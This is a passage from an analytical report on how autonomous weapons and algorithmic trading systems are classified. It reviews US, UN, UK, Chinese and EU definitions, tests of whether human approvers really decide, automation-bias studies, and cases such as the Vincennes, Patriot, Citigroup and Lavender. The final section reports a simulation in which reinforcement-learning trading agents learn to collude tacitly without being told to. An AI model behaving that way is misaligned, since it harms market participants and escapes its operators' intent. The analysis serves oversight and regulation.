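| Mine that recognises ships by sound | Excluded | Autonomous | Probably autonomous |
| Supervised gun in automatic mode | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous |
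| Drone that picks tanks from a selected formation | Semi-autonomous | Probably autonomous | Probably autonomous |

The directive covers some weapons that the other two definitions omit, because it also regulates semi-autonomous weapons and doesn't require that a weapon be lethal. The UN group's work concerns lethal weapons, though its draft says a weapon isn't excluded just because people can use it without killing anyone, for example to destroy equipment.

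The December draft isn't the final wording, which is in the report the group adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chair told delegates the following week that the report included a characterisation of these weapons, and Austria's delegate complained that a few countries had made last-minute changes to the text, some of them fundamental. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries agreed to it. A reviewer should take the agreed wording from the final report, which the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, and cite the December text only as a draft.

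The agreed report also refers to human judgment and control, which is again easy to mistake for a human in the loop. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said the references shouldn't "be read as requiring constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. Other countries may read them more strictly, so governments that agreed on the text may still disagree about what it requires of operators.

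### What is changing in US policy

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the 2023 directive and required a review every year afterwards. Web searches up to 4 December 2026 found no published revision, though the Pentagon may have issued one without publicising it. US law requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of any change. Reviewers should check the Pentagon's official directives website before relying on the 2023 text.

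The memorandum leaves the directive's definitions of weapon classes unchanged. It orders the Pentagon to ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and to keep the directive consistent with the memorandum's own policy. That policy requires AI systems to be controllable, which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to take corrective action. A person on the loop could satisfy this requirement. The memorandum therefore gives the Pentagon little reason to add a requirement for a human in the loop, though it doesn't forbid one.

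Just Security argues for a modest update, with clearer limits on specific target groups and an explanation of where AI agents belong. AI agents are programs that would plan and carry out several steps of a task, for example by comparing reports and proposing a plan of attack. Under the 2023 text, an agent that only proposes attacks is treated like the software that nominates rocket launchers. A clearer rule would matter most for agents connected to weapons, because a change of settings could be enough to give one permission to fire.

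The US military has also revised its targeting doctrine, which sets out how it decides what to attack. It approved the new version in April 2026 without publishing it, but Bloomberg reviewed the document and quoted a new chapter on the future of targeting in a June article on NDTV. The chapter says that in current practice "a human initiates actions", and predicts a move towards "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The document warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight, and it keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war.

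When Bloomberg asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official replied that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets" and that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. This doesn't contradict the doctrine, because the official was describing the present and the chapter is about the future. But a reader could wrongly conclude that the United States has no autonomous weapons. Phalanx in automatic mode selects and strikes incoming missiles by itself, so the official's statement can be accurate only if the Pentagon doesn't count the gun's software as AI. It would be fair not to call software that follows fixed rules AI, but the directive classifies weapons by what they do, regardless of the technique their software uses.

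"Initiates actions" is also too vague to classify a system. If software sends a surveillance drone to look at a suspicious truck while an officer watches, it has initiated an action but hasn't engaged a target. If the software attacks the truck unless the officer stops it in time, the system is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon under the 2023 directive. Unless the truck was part of an attack on a ship, base or vehicle, the exemptions for defending them wouldn't apply, and the Pentagon would need to approve the weapon at senior level or waive the review.

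## Checking whether the person who approves is really deciding

A missile battery that needs an officer's approval to fire counts as a decision aid, and as semi-autonomous under Directive 3000.09. But if the officer approves every target without checking it, the battery fires at whatever its software proposes, and the approval step only adds a delay of a few seconds.

Nadibaidze argues in *Do AI Decision Support Systems ‘Support’ Humans in Military Decision-Making* that a human's presence doesn't guarantee human judgement, and that analysts and operators need time and space to deliberate. *From model failure to system harm*, a paper on AI in healthcare, says that clinicians need knowledge, authority and an effective opportunity to intervene. A compliance officer or weapons reviewer can check whether an approver had most of these things without guessing at anyone's state of mind.

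### Five checks

Time per decision is the easiest thing to measure. Suppose a program proposes 400 orders during a trading day of eight and a half hours, and one trader approves them all. She has about 76 seconds for each if she does nothing else. That is enough for a proper check, which might take 40 seconds: 20 to compare the price with the market, 10 to look at the firm's existing position and 10 to glance at the news. But if the log shows a median of three seconds between proposal and click, she can't have made those checks on at least half of the orders. The compliance officer should ask for the median as well as the average, because a few orders that sat on the screen over lunch can pull the average up. A long time doesn't prove that the trader checked the order, since she may have been on the phone.

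The approver also needs information that doesn't come from the software. A gunner with a thermal sight has it, and so does a trader whose prices come from a different supplier than the program's. If the trader and the program use the same faulty feed, the proposed price will match her screen even though it is wrong. The software's explanation of its own output may not help. *From model failure to system harm* describes a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and showing the clinicians image-based explanations didn't significantly reduce that loss.

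A "reject" button alone doesn't give an approver the authority to refuse. If accepting takes one click, while refusing takes a written justification and a call to a superior, a busy approver will accept doubtful cases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggested annotations and were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra effort. A reviewer can count the steps needed to accept and to refuse, and ask whether anyone has suffered for refusing.

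An approver's competence depends partly on whether they could do the task without the aid. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation with 20 trainee radiologists at two levels of training. Training level had a strong protective effect against automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without checking it. The odds of this bias in one group were about a tenth of those in the other (odds ratio 0.09), though with so few trainees the true effect could be much weaker. An approver should also know where the aid tends to fail. For example, an officer who knows that a classifier has no category for crop-spraying aircraft will look harder when it labels a slow, low-flying aircraft over farmland in May as a drone.

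The fifth check is the record of refusals. It should show what the approver refused and why, whether a superior reversed the refusal, and who turned out to be right. Many systems log only the orders that went out, so nobody can count the refusals. The record should also include dates, because people's use of an aid changes over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2018 study by Stevenson in which Kentucky judges adjusted their decisions to a risk-assessment tool, then gradually returned to their earlier habits. The result of a check made in the first month may therefore be wrong by the second year.

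### Why an approval rate proves so little

A high approval rate doesn't show whether traders are really deciding. If they approve 97% of a program's recommendations, the program may be good, or the traders may not be paying attention.

The table assumes 100 recommendations and an approver who never refuses a correct one.

| Aid and approver | Wrong recommendations | Share of errors caught | Approved | Errors let through |
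|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good aid, perfect approver | 3 | 100% | 97 | 0 |
| Weaker aid, inattentive approver | 10 | 30% | 97 | 7 |
| Weaker aid, attentive approver | 10 | 80% | 92 | 2 |

The approvers in the first two rows have the same approval rate, but one lets through no errors and the other lets through seven. An approver who refused three recommendations at random, to look diligent, would also approve 97% and let through nearly all ten errors.

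In general,

approval rate = 1 − *ec* − (1 − *e*)*f*

where *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* is the share of wrong ones the approver refuses, and *f* is the share of right ones she refuses. The log supplies one number, and there are three unknowns. More data of the same kind won't help, since a million approvals give a more precise 97% and nothing else.

To measure *c*, an expert has to prepare recommendations she knows are wrong, mix them with real ones and count how many of these planted errors the approver refuses. Airport security services do something similar when they insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of ordinary bags. Once *c* is known, the log can be used to estimate how many real recommendations are wrong. If the approver refuses 3% of real recommendations, catches 30% of planted errors and rarely refuses a correct recommendation, then about 10% of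 the real recommendations are wrong, and the approver is accepting most of the wrong ones.

A small test can only separate very good approvers from very bad ones. An approver who catches 30% of errors on average would catch eight or more out of ten planted errors in only about one test in 600. But if an approver catches eight out of ten, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. Catching 40 out of 50 narrows that range to between 66% and 90%. On the desk with 400 orders a day, planting 50 errors at two a day would take five weeks.

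The planted errors should resemble the aid's real mistakes. A misplaced decimal point is easy to spot, and an approver who catches every one may still miss a plausible price that the program calculated from stale data. The errors should also be rare. If a third of recommendations are wrong during the test, the approver will soon become suspicious and may catch far more errors than she would in her normal work.

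The danger of planting an error is that it might get through. On a trading desk, software can hold back a planted order after the trader approves it. For weapons, the safest place to plant an error is a simulator or an exercise, but the officer knows that no real missile will launch and may behave differently. A headquarters that reviews lists of proposed targets could plant false entries in real lists if a second team removed them before the lists went any further, but a mistake by that team could kill someone. A reviewer might reasonably accept a less realistic test to avoid that risk.

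Some errors never reach the approver. If the aid fails to flag a missile, the officer has nothing to approve, and the approval rate stays the same. In a simulator, a tester can delete a real threat from the software's list, leave it on the radar display, and see whether the officer notices.

According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, one condition of real control is that the system's behaviour responds to the human's reasons. Planted errors test this directly, because they give the approver a good reason to refuse and the tester can see whether that reason changes what the system does.

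### What experiments have found

Earlier sections treated decision selection as the most important function for classification. A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which Jamieson and Skraaning discuss, provides some evidence for this. Each experiment compared people working with more and less automation on tasks such as air traffic control and supervising drones. The meta-analysis ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by how well people performed, then measured how closely the two rankings agreed using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when the rankings match perfectly and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

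When the automation worked, more automation was associated with better performance, with an average tau of 0.51 across 16 experiments. When it failed and people had to take over, those who had relied on more automation did worse, with an average of −0.34 across nine experiments. The contrast was much stronger in six experiments that spanned both automated information analysis and automated action selection, where the averages were 0.68 when the automation worked and −0.90 when it failed. People who still chose the action themselves seem to have understood the situation better, so they coped better when the automation failed.

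The −0.90 is less conclusive than it looks. Apparently only two of the six experiments tested a breakdown, and most of the participants across all 18 experiments were students. A complete breakdown is also easier to notice than one bad recommendation among many good ones. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experimental data can predict performance in any reasonably complex system. The meta-analysis is a good reason to examine aids that recommend actions most closely, but it can't be used to estimate how often an air-defence crew would catch a bad recommendation.

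Experiments with planted errors come closer to the approver's situation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with the help of what they believed was a new AI product. In the first 10 cases the suggested rating was always right, which built the radiologists' trust. In the next 40 it was wrong 12 times. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better when the suggestion was wrong, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

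Asking people how much they trust an aid is a poor substitute for such a test. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants reported less trust in the wrong recommendations than in the right ones, yet accepted half of the wrong ones. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied more on correct than on incorrect advice but relied little on the AI overall. The dermatologists were specialists working on skin images, which may explain some of the difference.

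The largest experiment on military decisions is Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023, published in a journal in 2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, based on features such as the shape of its tail. Participants had seven or ten seconds. They gave an answer, received advice attributed to an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong, and in some rounds there was none.

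People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. The chance of switching in response to the AI's advice was about 20% for those who knew least about AI, 25% for those who knew a little, and 16% for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as beginners being overconfident in AI and becoming less so as they learn more. People who did well in the practice rounds also switched less often.

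But switching isn't always a mistake. Participants got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, and random guessing between the two possible answers would average 2.5. Someone who is nearly guessing may be sensible to follow an adviser that has "undergone extensive testing". The experiment is therefore better evidence about who takes advice than about who relies on it too much.

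Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the earlier sample of similar age and education. They analysed the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could verify the answer by eye. Cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 3.9% of these trials and the public in 9.0%, counting trials in which the AI was right. For trials with wrong advice only, their statistical model estimates that cadets switched 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%.

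Cadets switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in training, whereas the public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the cadets' results, but acknowledge they can't prove it. The cadets were already better at the task, scoring 77% in practice against 52% for the public, although the model adjusts for this. They also took the test in 2025, three years after the public, when many more people had used AI.

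The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and calls this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. That number is probably too high, because the cadet trials seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer, so the cadet had nothing to switch. The analysis includes 516 cadet trials, which is almost exactly the total number of easy rounds with AI advice (236 × 5 × 44% ≈ 519).

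The cadets' results are much more encouraging than the radiologists', perhaps partly because the cadets had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, while the radiologists rated each mammogram with the suggestion in view. The tasks also differed in difficulty, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order. Still, a firm or an armed force could easily try having the software hide its recommendation until the approver has entered her own, at least for a sample of cases. This would add several seconds each time, which a trader can usually spare but a ship's crew under missile attack can't.

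### Four cases

Accident investigators often have to decide whether to look for the failure in the aid, in the person, or in the screens, training, staffing and rules that connect them. The answer determines the remedy, since retraining an officer won't fix a faulty classifier.

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas. About seven minutes later the ship shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. They treat the case as a warning about algorithm aversion.

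The US Navy's own investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports a narrower version of this claim. Aegis couldn't identify an aircraft's type by itself. Its recorded data correctly showed an aircraft climbing steadily and sending a civilian transponder code, but crew members misread the data and reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. One operator had also picked up a military code, probably from another aircraft still on the ground at Bandar Abbas.

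The displays made the misreading easier. The large ones in front of the captain didn't show altitude, so somebody had to compare a series of numbers on a small screen to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. The investigation recommended changing the display. An approval step protects people only if the person who approves receives correct information. The captain had years of training and the authority to hold fire, but he had only a few minutes and relied on what his crew told him.

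During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid. They say an organisational habit of defaulting to automated settings made it worse.

According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of the Tornado accident, Patriot's software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and received no friendly reply from its transponder. The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The battery also lacked much of its communications equipment, so the crew had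 a poor picture of what else was in the sky.

In this case the aid was wrong, and the crew followed their training. That training might have suited a war with hundreds of incoming missiles, but a Defense Science Board task force later counted only nine ballistic-missile engagements in the campaign, against about 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties. With those numbers, software that mistook one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile would produce about four false alarms alongside nine real ones. Crews should have checked whether a target labeled "missile" really was one, but nobody had given them the time, information or training to do so.

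**Citigroup, 2022.** The trading case is different because the software's warnings were right and the trader dismissed them. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the investigation by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) describes what happened. On the morning of 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but typed that value into the field for the number of units. The order system built a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion, more than 7,600 times the intended amount.

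A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode all the warnings that traders could override. Two hard blocks, which no trader could override, stopped $248 billion of the basket. A second pop-up showed the total value of the rest, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". After further automatic blocks, $189 billion of orders went to an execution algorithm that split them up for sale over the rest of the day.

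Other controls suspended 242 of the orders while the algorithm was selling. The trader cancelled the rest at 09:10, 14 minutes after placing the order, by which time the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares. An index of continental European shares had dropped by just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

Reading 711 warnings at two seconds each would have taken almost 24 minutes, so nobody could have expected the trader to read them all. Dismissing the second pop-up is harder to excuse, because it contained one very large number. But a trader who dismisses pop-ups all day may stop reading them, and the FCA criticised Citigroup for letting traders override multiple alerts without scrolling down. It also found that the London desk had no hard block on the total value of a basket, although the New York desk had had one since 2013. Because of staff leave, the team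 that normally monitored such orders had handed over to another desk, which didn't escalate the alerts. A third team raised the matter by email at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled.

The trader made two mistakes, but the regulators fined the firm for how it had set up its controls. The FCA fined it £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, fined it another £33.9 million (PRA, *Final Notice*, 2024). That emphasis seems right, because anyone can easily type a number into the wrong box. The hard blocks did far more good that morning than either confirmation, and they didn't depend on the trader's attention.

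**Lavender and the Gospel, from 2023.** The facts of the fourth case are disputed. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 described two Israeli targeting tools, citing six unnamed intelligence officers. The Gospel recommended buildings, and Lavender marked people as suspected militants, at one stage as many as 37,000. The six said that a check of several hundred of Lavender's results had found about 90% to be correct, and that after that check officers often spent around 20 seconds on each person, mostly to confirm that the target was a man.

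The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied this in a statement to The Guardian, saying that they don't use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. They described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must independently examine each target to verify that it meets the conditions in international law.

Outside researchers disagree about which account to believe. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by The Washington Post, think the early reports of decisions within seconds were "likely incorrect" and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders were willing to accept. Nadibaidze says the tools may have been intended as databases for analysts, but in practice appear to have been used to validate targets. A longer review by Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), *AI in Military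 Decision Support Systems*, cautions that without privileged access it is difficult to identify the precise role of such a system in any particular use of force.

If the +972 account is accurate, the problem was mainly how approval was arranged. A 10% error rate among 37,000 people would mean 3,700 were wrongly marked, and checking that a target is male can catch only the women among them. An officer could do that check perfectly and still approve almost every error. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the arrangement is still the main thing that should be examined, because commanders chose how much doubt to accept. If the IDF's description is right, there should be records of how long analysts' independent examinations took and how many proposed targets the analysts rejected.

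The IDF hasn't published such records. In 2023 its website said the goal for the Gospel was a complete match between the machine's recommendation and the identification made by a person. Like a 97% approval rate, a complete match could occur whether the analysts were careful or inattentive.

### When a score counts as the decision

In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered approvals of this kind in a data protection case. A woman in Germany had been refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a score estimating how likely she was to repay. When she asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the loan decisions.

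Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. On its face, this right didn't apply to SCHUFA, because SCHUFA only produced a score and a bank decided whether to refuse the loan.

The court ruled on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21, that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges were worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to ask the bank about a score it hadn't calculated and couldn't explain, while the agency that could explain the score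 wouldn't have to.

The ruling doesn't govern share orders or missile strikes, because Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions about individuals and the GDPR doesn't cover national security. But trading and military regulators could borrow the ruling's test, and treat a recommendation as the decision whenever the person who approves it draws strongly on it.

In trading, the test would help when a program proposes an order on screen and waits for a trader to click. EU law leaves it unclear whether such a program has "made a decision", and how traders use the screen is a better guide than whether it has a button. The gap that worried the court can also arise when a firm buys trading recommendations from a supplier, since the supplier knows how the model works and the trader responsible for the order doesn't.

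The argument is stronger for military targeting, because stand-alone software that only nominates targets falls outside Directive 3000.09, however closely officers follow its recommendations. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) draw on reported Israeli practice to argue that such tools are increasingly used in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and that they can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement. Jimena Sofía Viveros Álvarez, a member of a UN advisory body on AI, writes on an ICRC blog that the speed and volume of recommendations can reduce human control to "merely pressing a button". She wants decision aids to undergo legal review as rigorous as that for weapons. A SCHUFA-style test would give reviewers a reason to require such a review.

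The main objection to the "draws strongly" test is that, like the approval rate, it would not distinguish a careful officer with an excellent aid from one who approves everything without reading it.

It would also make classification unstable. The same program could be an aid on one desk and an automated decision on the next, and the firm might need months of logs to discover which rules applied. Under ESMA's approach, the firm would know on the first day, because the test is whether software set a parameter of the order. Article 22 also exists partly so that a person can demand human intervention and contest the result, which nobody on a target list can do before the strike. Calling the nomination "the decision" would help them little unless it led to better checks, and it might encourage officers to think that the choice wasn't theirs, which matters when others later ask who is to blame.

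Some of these problems come from treating agreement with the software as evidence of its influence. Horowitz and Kahn's design suggests a better measure, which is how often people change their judgments after seeing the software's recommendations. Suppose an officer judges 100 possible targets before seeing the recommendations and agrees with 80 of them. After seeing them, she approves 97. The software has changed her mind in 17 cases, which the approval rate alone would not show. Planting errors in the recommendations would then show whether she still notices when the software is wrong.

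If the software changes many of her decisions and she catches most planted errors, she is using a good aid well, and it should still be classed as an aid. If she catches few of them, her approval adds very little. The battery is still at level 5 on the ten-level scale because it waits for her, but a reviewer would be right to ask for the testing and limits that an autonomous system would need. The SCHUFA test is therefore more useful for choosing which approvals to test than for classifying systems. A trading firm could apply it to its logs every quarter and plant errors in the proposed orders at any desk where traders almost never depart from them.

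## Whether it matters that the rules were written or learned

A firm can plant errors in a program's recommendations whether programmers wrote its rules or it learned them from data. Governments and regulators disagree about whether that difference should affect classification. Some classify a system by what it leaves people to decide. Others classify by technique, and call software autonomous only when it infers, adapts or pursues a goal in ways its makers didn't specify.

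### Classifying by human role

US weapons policy and EU trading law both classify systems by the role a human plays. Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon that selects and engages targets by itself is autonomous whether it runs on a neural network or if-then rules. The directive adds some duties for weapons that use AI, such as following the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, but these don't affect how the weapon is classified. MiFID II doesn't distinguish between techniques either. In its 2026 briefing, ESMA lists strategies driven by machine learning alongside ordinary quantitative models and treats them the same way.

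An outsider can check a classification of this kind. A reviewer can observe whether a gun fires without an officer's approval, but she would need the source code, and perhaps the training records, to learn how it recognises targets. A supplier can also replace written rules with learned ones in an update without changing the controls. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes such a change in military decision aids, which date from the 1970s. Early developers built intricate decision trees by hand, while recent ones increasingly train the software on data.

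Many products combine written rules with learned models, so neither "written" nor "learned" describes the whole product. MetaConstellation, from the American software company Palantir, uses learned models to find vehicles and other objects in images. Palantir claims that it can also alert operators when the data meet a rule they have written. Wood and colleagues want people in such debates to avoid the word "AI" where possible and name the particular system they mean.

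### British and Chinese definitions

Britain's Ministry of Defence used a much stricter definition in a 2011 doctrine note on unmanned aircraft, and repeated it in 2017. An autonomous system had to understand higher-level intent and direction, and choose a course of action from several alternatives without depending on human oversight. People could predict its overall activity but perhaps not its individual actions. A system that followed predefined rules was only "automated", because anyone who knew the rules could predict what it would do.

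By this standard, a Phalanx gun that finds and fires at a missile by itself is automated, and so is almost every weapon in service. Britain could therefore promise not to develop autonomous weapons and still keep every weapon it owned. In 2018 a House of Lords committee criticised the definition for differing from those of most other governments.

The ministry has since shifted its focus towards the role humans play. In its 2022 policy on military AI, it opposes weapons that operate without meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement, whether or not the weapons can understand intent. But it hasn't adopted a new definition. Another Lords committee asked for one in December 2023, and the government declined.

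China's 2018 position paper for the UN weapons talks also set strict criteria for lethal autonomous weapons. Lawfare, a website on security and law, lists the paper's five criteria and calls the definition very narrow. The weapon had to be lethal, operate without human intervention throughout its task, be impossible to stop once started, and kill regardless of conditions and targets. The fifth criterion was "evolution", meaning that the weapon learned from its environment and expanded its abilities beyond what people expected.

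Few commanders would want a weapon with all five characteristics, since they couldn't stop it or rely on it to spare their own troops. A manufacturer could easily avoid the definition by adding a stop command or freezing the software after training. In April 2018 China's delegation said it wanted to ban only the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. On the same day the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms, according to *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018), an article from the Washington research centre CNAS. The ban would not have covered a swarm that accepted a recall order, because the definition excludes weapons that can be stopped.

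In 2022, China kept the five characteristics but used them to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. It added a category of "acceptable" weapons, which can be highly autonomous as long as people can suspend them. In China's terms, a weapon that cannot learn can therefore now count as autonomous, though not as unacceptable.

Neither country blocked the consensus on the UN expert group's September 2026 report. A weapon with fixed rules could count as autonomous under the characterisation in the group's December 2025 draft. But accepting a UN report doesn't oblige either government to change its doctrine.

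### The EU's definition of an AI system

The EU's AI Act is the most developed law that classifies systems by the technique they use, although it defines AI rather than autonomy. Under Article 3(1), an AI system is a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". These outputs can be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment.

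The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (approved in draft in February 2025 and issued in final form on 29 July) require an AI system to be capable of inference. The system doesn't have to adapt, so a model that never changes after training still counts. It also needs very little autonomy. Software that works out a recommendation by itself from data a person typed in is independent enough. A decision aid can therefore be "autonomous" in the Act's sense even when a person makes every decision.

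The Act isn't meant to cover systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The guidelines give several examples of software that falls outside the definition:

- a database that finds every customer who bought a certain product last month
- a dashboard that shows sales figures without recommending what to promote
- a chess program that searches through moves and scores positions by preset rules
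- a forecast that always predicts a share's historical average price

However, whether software counts as AI doesn't depend only on whether its rules were written or learned. An expert system can be AI even if specialists wrote all its rules, because the program combines them to reach new conclusions. The Commission gives the example of an early medical program that worked from symptoms to a diagnosis. The guidelines also exclude some software that learns from data, such as models that only speed up an established calculation or perform no better than a simple average.

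Some of the distinctions are hard to apply. The guidelines list "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that can make software AI, but exclude the chess program, which also searches. A trading firm with a hand-written program that compares thousands of ways to split an order and picks the cheapest could find support for calling it AI or for saying it isn't. Under the guidelines, long use is one sign that software only does basic data processing, but a program's age is a poor guide to how predictable its behaviour is. The Commission acknowledges that no list can settle every case, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

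A trading tool can count as algorithmic trading under MiFID II without counting as AI under the AI Act, and vice versa. A volume-participation algorithm that multiplies market volume by 10% is algorithmic trading, but it probably isn't AI. A model that has learned to rank shares is probably AI, but it may not be algorithmic trading if it only gives a dealer a list of names.

Many tools meet both definitions, and ESMA says that an algorithmic trading system that does so must also comply with the AI Act. This currently adds few duties because the Act doesn't list AI-based algorithmic trading as a high-risk use, though the list is subject to annual review. Transparency duties may apply if the system is intended to interact directly with people, such as a trading assistant with a chat window.

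ESMA applies the existing trading rules to AI, although they don't mention it. Firms must assess and validate their trading algorithms every year, and ESMA wants regulators to check how that assessment takes account of AI. Compliance staff must already have a general understanding of how the algorithms work. ESMA concludes that a firm must be able to explain how AI affects its algorithms' decisions. Whether a tool's rules were written or learned therefore doesn't affect whether it counts as algorithmic trading, but it affects what the firm must explain.

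Weapons are largely outside the AI Act, because Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An army's target-ranking software is exempt, but the exclusion wouldn't cover the same image-recognition program if the manufacturer sold it to a port authority for finding stolen lorries.

### A mine and a target-ranking aid

The table compares four systems by technique and human role.

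| | Advises a person | Acts without approval |
|---|---|---|
| **Written rules** | Formula that ranks incoming missiles by arrival time | Naval mine with preset triggers |
| **Learned rules** | Aid that has learned to rank possible targets | Trading agent that has learned when to buy and sell |

The columns group the systems by human role, and the rows group them by technique. The mine and the target-ranking aid are in opposite corners, so both classifications separate them. By human role, the mine is autonomous because nobody approves the explosion, while the aid is not, because an officer chooses the target. By technique, the aid is more advanced and the mine is a simple automatic device.

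Grouping systems by technique puts the mine with a formula that only reorders a list on a screen, and the target-ranking aid with a program that spends a firm's money without anyone's approval. A reviewer therefore can't rely on technique to tell whether a person decides on each action. In the dispute over Lavender, too, a great deal depends on how officers checked the names, whatever technique produced them.

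Defenders of the technique test can reply that people make decisions when they write rules. The mine's designers chose the magnetic field and the sound that would set it off, so they decided in advance about a class of ships. The developers of the ranking aid chose its training examples and its goal, but nobody chose the rule it uses, and perhaps nobody can state it. In that sense, a system with learned rules involves less human decision-making than one with written rules.

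This is a good argument for treating learned systems with more care, but a less convincing reason to call the mine non-autonomous. Its designers never decided to sink a particular ship, and a hospital ship with a similar field and sound would also set it off. The difference between written and learned rules is also one of degree. Ten thousand hand-written rules can interact in ways no programmer expected, while an engineer can plot a learned rule with two inputs on a sheet of paper. It therefore makes more sense to classify systems by the human's role and to record separately how they got their rules.

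### Trading agents that learned not to compete

Whether the rules were written or learned matters because learned rules can produce behaviour that nobody requested. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which trading programs earned more than they should have under competition. The programs could not message each other, and nobody had told them to cooperate.

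In the basic version, two programs trade a new asset each period. Each program is given the asset's exact value and profits by buying below it or selling above it. "Noise traders" place random orders. A market maker sees only the combined total of the programs' and noise traders' orders, and sets a higher price when that total shows more buying. Other investors respond to the price but not to news about the asset's value.

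A simplified example shows why the programs would earn more by trading less. Suppose a share is worth €2.40 more than the market expects, and every 10,000 shares bought raise the price by €1. With no noise, the profits are as follows.

| Shares bought by A and B | Price rise | Profit of A | Profit of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 8,000 (competition) | €1.60 | €6,400 | €6,400 |
| 6,000 and 6,000 (cartel) | €1.20 | €7,200 | €7,200 |
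| 9,000 and 6,000 (A breaks ranks) | €1.50 | €8,100 | €5,400 |

Both programs earn €800 more as a cartel than as competitors. But if B buys 6,000 shares, A can make another €900 by buying 9,000. Economists therefore expect the cartel to collapse unless something keeps A from doing this.

The programs in the simulation use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards. Each program keeps a table with an estimated value for every order size in every situation. A situation consists of the last period's price and asset value, and the current asset value. After each trade, the program updates one entry:

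new estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (profit + *ρ* × best estimate for the next situation)

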